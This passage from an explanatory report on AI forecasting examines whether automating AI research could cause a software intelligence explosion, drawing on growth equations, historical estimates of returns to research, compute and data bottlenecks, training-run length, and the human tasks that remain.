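- **λ** (lambda) is the strength of the response to extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they repeat one another's work.
- **β** (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. More labour raises this rate and past progress lowers it. If β is 1 and labour stays constant, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

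E depends mainly on hiring while people do the research, but it would depend on A if AI did all of it. An improvement that halved the computing power needed to run an AI researcher would let the same chips run twice as many, so E would double whenever A did. That gives E = kA, where k is a constant. For improvements that make models more capable instead of reducing the computing power they need, the equation holds only if a model's value as a researcher rises in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues call that assumption "potentially questionable".

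Putting kA in place of E gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take:

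4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software would be 512 times better than at the start, and progress would be more than ten times faster. The table compares this example with steady growth and a case in which diminishing returns slow progress.

| Values | r | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 1.39 | 3.4 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
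| λ = β | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.2 months | 13.6 months | 75 months |

In the last case each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so the same improvement takes more than six years.

Although r determines whether progress accelerates, how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If both numbers in Chan and colleagues' example were half as large, r would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster. The example's λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) caps λ at 1. The data may determine the ratio of λ and β more precisely than either number alone, in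 which case the 17-month estimate is less reliable than the value of r.

### What past data say about r

Researchers can estimate r from the period when humans did the research. If software quality and research labour both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. For example, if software quality doubled six times while research labour doubled four times, r is 1.5.

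The values in Chan and colleagues' example are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three fields of AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the rate of software progress in each field with growth in the number of people publishing papers in it. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two intervals extend well below 1, and the third starts just above it.

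Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with r somewhere between 1 and 4. A study of computer chess, which has decades of good records, estimated r at 0.83.

The newest estimate, made in October 2026 by Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, relies mainly on how much computing power a finished model needs to do a task to a fixed standard. This determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on its chips. Earlier estimates used training efficiency instead. Half the weight in the new estimate comes from the falling price of running openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and the rest from three older measures of training efficiency. Together these measures suggest that efficiency grew about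 2.5-fold a year, while staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

An r of 1.07 means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the data, r was above 1 in 56% of cases, but Tadepalli warns that data this noisy can't support a precise probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would happen, more than all the other inputs together. (The simulated explosion also required AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.)

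### How the estimates could be wrong

Growth in computing power could inflate estimates of r. Laboratories were buying far more chips while they adopted better algorithms, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to software may have depended on the chips. The Transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Tadepalli cites a reconstruction of progress between 2012 and 2023 that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and dividing that out leaves a gain of about 2.6-fold. Using only that remainder would put r at about 0.1.

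That figure is probably much too low for a laboratory that stopped adding chips today. Its existing stock is enormous, so it could still use new ideas that work only at large scale, but it would lose the extra benefit that older ideas gain as training runs grow.

Counting authors as labour could bias r in either direction. Suppose again that software quality doubled six times while the number of authors doubled four times, giving an r of 1.5. If language models also benefited from work in a neighbouring field that was growing more slowly, the true research effort might have doubled only three times, and r would be 2. If the neighbouring field was growing faster and effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2.

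The same problem affects estimates based on laboratory staff. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grew by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that rate would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Laboratories use ideas from outside, so some of that workforce belongs in the calculation. But counting the computing power that laboratories use for experiments as a research input would lower r to 0.8.

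Some omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the software that lets models use tools, which have contributed a lot to recent progress. They also treat better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, which understates the value of greater ability if having more researchers can't make up for having less talented ones.

The equation also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports conflicting results on the effect of such a shortage from two versions of its model.

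The existing estimates of r make acceleration plausible but don't show that it would happen. Most are close enough to 1 that a reasonable change in what counts as research labour can move r across that threshold. Even if r is above 1, it would have to stay there long enough to matter. Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration assumes that r stays constant while software becomes 512 times better, which means that new ideas don't start getting harder to find at a faster rate as the field uses up the good ones.

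### Waiting for the next generation

In the growth equation, a better algorithm adds to the research workforce as soon as it exists. In reality, someone has to build it into a model, and that model has to do some research before the next improvement arrives. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and shows that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

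Ord replaces continuous growth with steps, in which each generation improves software quality by an amount that depends on the level already reached. If every generation takes three months, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so software quality can't become infinite by then, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

With Chan and colleagues' values, this stepwise form shows how much a delay could matter. If improvements reach the AI researchers only every three months, when a laboratory finishes a new model, the first generation makes software about 40% better, the second adds another 46%, and the tenth multiplies quality fivefold. Progress accelerates, but after 18 months software would be only about 18 times better, compared with 16 times under steady doubling every 4.5 months and more than 500 times without the delay. The delayed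 version would reach a 500-fold gain about a year later.

Growth could become infinite by a certain date only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Ord gives an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers think twice as fast, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and growth would not become infinite by any date.

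Ord thinks each round of self-improvement will probably reach a minimum length. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that soon stops helping if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pre-training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He suggests that progress might speed up while AI shortens these rounds, settle into much faster exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

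This makes early signs of an explosion hard to interpret. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, economists' usual equation would suggest that it was heading for infinity, but growth that continued in the same pattern would never get there. Ord regards evidence that returns are above the threshold as a reason to expect an explosion, though a limited one, because returns can change later. He suggests that governments could require laboratories to report their generation times. (In his paper the letter r stands for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for λ/β.)

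### How many researchers can work at once

Extra researchers also help only if they have different work to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between making goods and making ideas. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper produce no more knowledge than one.

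The growth equation allows for some duplication of effort through λ, but it sets no limit on how fast progress can go. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times faster, and a million times as many make it a thousand times faster. Higher values of λ soon give absurd results. If a laboratory replaced 2,000 researchers overnight with 20 million equally capable AI systems, then at λ = 1.40 progress would become about 400,000 times faster, and software quality would double in 30 seconds. Chan and colleagues' example avoids this because it starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump that would occur when AI first took over the work.

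Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, thinks there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at any given time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

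Trammell sees two reasons why such limits apply to AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, each of which has to wait for the one before. More chips can run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Second, researchers have to make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI systems may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI systems replace human researchers, but he considers the shared biases of copies of one model a severe limitation at present.

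What happens after that depends on how quickly the coordination tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition on r still applies.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

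Historical estimates of r can therefore rule out an explosion in Trammell's model, but they can't establish that one would happen. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, the model gives no explosion from a fixed stock of inputs. If software has improved faster, an explosion might occur, depending on the coordination tools. Past data provide little evidence about those tools because, in Trammell's view, research was usually short of researchers rather than of ways to use them.

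Trammell nevertheless thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. Automated researchers could get smarter as well as more numerous, and developers might eventually make them more varied in their thinking than a human team. He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see how large a group gets before its agents start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

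### Why the equation's infinity is not a forecast

If r stays above 1, software quality in the growth equation becomes infinite on a definite date. In Chan and colleagues' example, all the doubling times add up to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. That date comes less than two months after progress becomes ten times faster.

Chan and colleagues call this result impossible. Some problems have to be solved in order, and hardware can run only so fast. Economists have also tested equations of this kind mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes the infinity will happen. He thinks the equation could still be useful if it described a large part of the rise, as an exponential can fit the start of an S-curve.

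Estimates of how far software can improve give a rough idea of where the equation would fail. In one model, Forethought assumed that fully automated AI research could make AI between a million and ten million billion (10¹⁶) times more efficient before reaching effective limits. The 512-fold improvement in Chan and colleagues' example is far below the lower figure, so a tenfold acceleration could happen before software reached its limits. But with their values, software would also go from the lower limit to the higher one in less than three days. No laboratory could train and test one frontier model in that time, let alone the dozens of generations this might take.

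Even infinite efficiency would not mean infinite intelligence. Ord points out that some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. When a machine stops making mistakes, for example, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100%. Similarly, a laboratory with unlimited AI labour might still fail to produce a system good at everything, because today's training methods work best when a computer can check the answers.

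An intelligence explosion in the practical sense, years of progress within months, does not strictly require r to be above 1 either. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, and automation makes research ten times faster at the outset, the first doubling would take only two weeks and each later one would take 15% longer than the last. Software would become 512 times better in less than eight months, compared with more than three years at today's steady pace. With λ at 0.8, the tenfold start would need about 18 times as much effective research labour. This is a small increase compared with the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues think one company could run, provided that the laboratory had enough useful work for them to do at the same time.

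## Whether computing power, data and training time limit the speed

Millions of AI researchers would soon run out of useful work if they had to wait for chips. Researchers usually can't tell from theory alone whether a change to a neural network will help, so they train models to find out. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI researchers run on chips too, so a lab with a fixed number of them has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

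A shortage of computing power, data or training time could stop research from speeding up, cap its speed, or just delay the speed-up. If chips are scarce, the outcome depends mainly on how well extra labour can make up for running fewer experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

The *elasticity of substitution* (σ, sigma) measures how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing power. If σ is 2, a laboratory minimizing its costs will use four times (2²) as much computing power per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as much, because it can't easily replace people with chips. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

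The table shows how research effort changes when a laboratory adds researchers but no chips. It uses a standard formula, research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is computing power, L is labour and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Research effort, K and L all start at 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
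| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, chips limit the speed of progress no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that unlimited growth would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as the field advanced that a constant human workforce could cause an explosion on its own. They consider this fairly implausible. But a practical explosion doesn't need unlimited growth. A twofold limit on the speedup would rule one out, whereas a 32-fold limit would allow years of progress within months before chips became the main constraint.

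### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared computing power per employee with the cost of staff relative to chips, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

In their first version, the input is computing power itself. It became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the laboratories responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so a large AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

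The second version counts experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest training run. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest run grows 100-fold, such an experiment costs ten times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as firms do with an input they can't replace. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

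The two results differ because of whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which is still unknown. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments do have to grow, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem in that case, because they would also improve the full-size model that the experiments have to keep up with.

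The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research computing power, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that experiments used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. A constant error would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong, especially the second. The first result also depends on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Even with that value, research effort could still grow more than 300-fold if labour and chips had equal weights.

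Laboratories could produce better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Improvements that need scale

Researchers could get round a shortage of chips by testing ideas on small models, if the results held for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most valuable past improvements provide only a fraction of their benefit in small models.

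"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tries to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It first measures how much more computing power a small Transformer needs to reach the same performance when newer components are removed. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all the tested changes combined made less than a tenfold difference.

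They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced, at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to the Transformer had made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from contributed another factor of 3.7, and this gain also depended on scale. The two changes account for just over ten of the nearly twelve doublings in the 3,360-fold improvement that the team reconstructed. (Tadepalli's calculation used a larger total from an earlier version, but the part that does not depend on scale is about 2.6-fold in both.)

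These results make algorithmic progress harder to measure. If a laboratory trained the same modern design every year with more computing power, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, even though nobody had invented anything. The results also suggest that a shortage of chips could cause researchers to miss good ideas, because a method that helps only in large models may look worthless in a small test.

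However, this is a long extrapolation, because the team's largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and a recent large model can have hundreds of billions. The study also stops in 2023, before much of the progress that came from training models to reason.

Even so, the findings fit Pachocki's view that algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute". The correlation could have another cause, since companies that can afford the most chips can also hire the most sought-after researchers. But OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but this came after a large increase in its computing power, so the record doesn't show how much its AI agents contributed.

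DeepSeek is the usual example of progress without many chips. US export controls limited its access to the best ones. The final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better algorithms explain part of the difference, but Epoch AI points out that the most effective of them work best at large scale.

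### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that limited computing power probably won't prevent the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Economists' estimates from other industries imply that unlimited labour with fixed capital would raise output between 2-fold and 100-fold, with one estimate for American manufacturing implying about sixfold. Forethought considers these figures a poor guide to AI research because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply a laboratory's research labour thousands of times. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times faster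 if all of a laboratory's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

Better researchers could use chips more productively, for example by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already use very small models to predict how larger ones will perform, but one of the two studies they cite shows that such predictions can be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text. Their experiments were useful, but their rule put too little into text, partly because the models were so small. Researchers had to run larger experiments to discover the mistake, which a 2022 study corrected. This correction is the source of the 3.7-fold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

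Experiments could also need less computing power. Researchers could abandon unpromising ones early, and doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets them run twice as many at a given level of ability. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the frontier count. According to Forethought, the world can run fewer of these than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken it, since some of the measured progress may have come from the growth of the training runs themselves.

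Some improvements need hardly any experiments. A programmer can rewrite the code that performs a model's calculations and check almost at once whether it runs faster. AI is already good at this work, but the possible speedup is limited. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that code using 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Such improvements might therefore produce a spurt of progress that ends when they run out.

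Forethought estimated that σ was most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would let research become at least 30 times faster before reaching a ceiling. It gave a 10% to 40% chance of a very large explosion, in which better software alone would do as much for training in less than a year as a 100,000-fold increase in computing power. It called these numbers very tentative. In September 2026 Forethought accepted that improvements that depend on scale "could very plausibly block" a software-driven explosion. If progress were only half as fast when training runs stopped growing, the returns to research effort would also halve, and most estimates of those returns would fall below the threshold for acceleration.

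### When human text runs out

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. In subjects such as mathematics and programming, labs have partly replaced this text with tasks that a computer can check. AI research offers many such tasks, because an agent can change training code and measure the result.

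Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but not stop it. Better software means getting the same ability from less computing power and data, so software progress doesn't require an ever-growing supply of text. Researchers can also use the same text in many experiments.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the progress that researchers have credited to algorithms. Labs have been improving their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work, but neither method can produce much that is better than the best human work. Once AI passes the human level, it will have to create better material itself, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result.

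Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, so models that need many examples to learn something might be worse at working with the new design than with the Transformer. They could write the missing examples themselves, but that would take time and chips.

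Forethought expects these problems to make each step harder by about the same proportion, so each step would still take less time than the last. For instance, if every doubling of software quality took 50% longer, Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration would take about 25 months instead of 17. Forethought would be surprised if a lack of data more than doubled the length of an explosion.

This conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by about a third with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. That could happen if work far above human level became steadily harder to check.

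A lack of data could also delay the start. The internet contains a lot of code but few records of good judgement about which experiments to run, and models still have trouble applying what they learn from tasks with checkable answers to other work. Laboratories may have to create training material for most parts of AI research before they can automate that research. Automating other occupations later would require data on those jobs too. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in a job, though companies might refuse to share the recordings with an AI developer.

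### How long a model takes to train

A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because beyond that length a lab would do better to wait and start a shorter run with newer technology.

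Suppose a training run has to finish on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time, T, but commits the laboratory to older chips and algorithms. If these improve together at a continuous rate *g*, the value of the run is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/*g*. According to Epoch AI, algorithms become 3 times better each year and chips 1.35 times better for their price. That makes *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 a year, so the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months.

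The same calculation shows why long training runs need not delay an explosion for long. If AI made algorithms improve ten times faster, *g* would rise to about 11.3 and the longest worthwhile run would shrink to about one month. A one-month run uses a third as much computation as a three-month run on the same chips, but algorithms would become three times more efficient in about five weeks. Laboratories would have good reason to train more often, as long as each new model improved enough to justify the interruption.

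Post-training can improve the same model repeatedly without starting from scratch, and each improved version can help with the next round of research. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way around long training runs but say it is unclear how far it can go. If repeated post-training soon stopped working, progress would again have to wait for new models. That would slow an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it, as in Ord's stepwise version of the growth equation.

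### Chips, power and money

A software-driven explosion by definition needs no new chips, so slow hardware construction alone can't stop one. But if the best algorithms improve results only in ever-larger training runs, software can progress only as fast as companies can build hardware.

The supply of chips is still growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to a 2026 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by four to five times a year. Longer runs could account for the difference if their length grows 1.4-fold a year, since 3.3 × 1.4 is about 4.6. Once runs stop getting longer, laboratories will have to either accept slower growth or devote a larger share of their chips to each run, which would leave fewer for experiments.

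Larger projects also take longer to build. In a 2025 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power and that this amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. But Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and finishing it, which would delay the cluster until around 2035.

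Cunningham and colleagues write that electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy could limit the future supply of computing power. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, and Anthropic's has grown faster, but outside investors still fund most of their spending. If those investors lost confidence, computing power would grow more slowly. The labs would keep their existing chips, but whether those were enough for an intelligence explosion would depend on how much researchers could learn from small experiments.

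## Whether the tasks people still do hold back the rest

Even in a lab with plenty of chips and data, AI systems doing research could still have to wait for people. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, and at Anthropic, they review code more slowly than Claude writes it. Research could speed up sharply even if people kept some of these tasks, but the speed-up would sustain itself only if the share of work left to people kept shrinking quickly.

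### How a small human share limits the whole

Amdahl's law quantifies how much human tasks limit the overall speed-up. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process runs 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. AI's part then takes nine days and the human part still takes ten, so the project takes 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

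| AI's share of the work | AI's speed on that share | Speed of the whole project | Share of project time spent on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 90% | instant | 10 times | 100% |
| 99% | 10 times | 9.2 times | 9% |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times | 50% |

An AI that does 99% of the work ten times faster helps as much as one that does 90% of it a hundred times faster. Once AI is fast, a laboratory gains more by getting it to do a larger share of the work than by making it even faster.

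The last column illustrates the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When some activities improve quickly and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of total cost and eventually limit how fast the whole can improve. For example, factories need far fewer hours to make most goods than they once did, but a string quartet still needs four musicians for the full length of the piece, so live music has become expensive compared with manufactured goods. In the first row of the table, human tasks go from 10% of the project's time to 53%. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. A task that takes a researcher an hour a week today could therefore become a bottleneck later.

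### How far fast work can make up for slow work

Amdahl's law assumes that every step is indispensable, but research is a little more flexible. A team that can code and analyze results with little effort can test a doubtful idea that a more perceptive researcher would have rejected at once. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which they also use for the trade-off between researchers and chips.

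In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set σ between tasks at 1 (the Cobb–Douglas assumption). This removes the ceiling on output. If AI did 13% of the tasks and produced a thousand times as much on them, total output would rise to about 2.5 times its original level (1,000^0.13) and keep rising as AI produced more. Under Amdahl's law, automating 13% of the work could not raise output by more than 15%.

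In their model of the whole economy, AI helps improve software and chips, and higher output pays for more chips. They find that growth would become explosive if AI did only 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly than elsewhere.

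Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that the 13% figure assumes there are no bottlenecks. If people's tasks hold back the rest, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before and growth gradually slows, which they call "endogenous dampening". Automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. Even above the threshold, an explosion could take many decades if the feedback was barely strong enough. In one rough calculation, which also assumed no bottlenecks, fully automating software research, with a little automation elsewhere, led to a singularity within six years. The 13% figure shows how strong the feedback could be without bottlenecks, so it can't settle whether people's remaining tasks would hold it back.

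### Automation has to keep spreading

Tadepalli adds the bottleneck to the model by dividing AI research into many tasks, some share of which AI can do. Tadepalli calls that share *capability*. *Efficiency* is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The research tasks are complements (σ is below 1), so a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

An explosion then requires efficiency to grow fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, which is the usual condition that r is above 1. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers grows, but the tasks people still do come to limit the pace, as in the Baumol effect. If AI only becomes able to do more kinds of tasks, the same AI workforce is spread more thinly across them.

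The model also gives a ceiling on research speed when people do a share *h* of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited:

maximum speed-up = (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and a human share of 10% caps the speed-up at tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the cap is about 370-fold. The last few human tasks could therefore limit the speed-up severely or only mildly, depending on σ, and Tadepalli had to take the central value from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy.

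Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI completes half the time, to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. Given the spread of lengths in METR's set of 96 tasks, each doubling of the horizon brings about 60% of the remaining human work within AI's reach. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. At this rate, the human share falls by a factor of about 2.5 each time a laboratory doubles its cumulative research effort. The ceiling on research speed rises about 11-fold, though a doubling would be enough.

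The result is equivalent to a return to research effort of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion requires a return above 1. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Slow growth in efficiency was the only obstacle in 37%, and the tasks left to people were the only obstacle in 7%. Both conditions failed in the remaining 7%.

In this model, AI research can explode without ever being fully automated, as long as the human share keeps falling towards zero. But the estimate depends on treating a task's length as its difficulty. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to decide which of two projects should get the chips, so the calculation would count that decision as automated years ago. If people are left with tasks that are short but hard, their share will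 shrink more slowly than METR's trend implies. In the other direction, Tadepalli notes that the model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research taste than any person.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the whole loop instead of listing tasks. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research effort, the amount by which more capable AI raises research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms raise AI's capability. Progress accelerates without outside help if the product is above 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale.

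Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On a fixed stock of chips, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the next tripling to arrive as quickly, those seven points must triple research effort. The researchers estimate that each point must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15%.

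The available data suggest a gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which compounds to about 9% per point over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The 9% figure is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate the benefit and labour is only one input to research. But it is an average, and recent points have probably added more than early ones.

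Another method in the paper is a more demanding test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the effect of one point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15%, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget this way. No laboratory has published that share, and the multiplier comes from research done in 2023.

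In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The index may also be a poor guide to research ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

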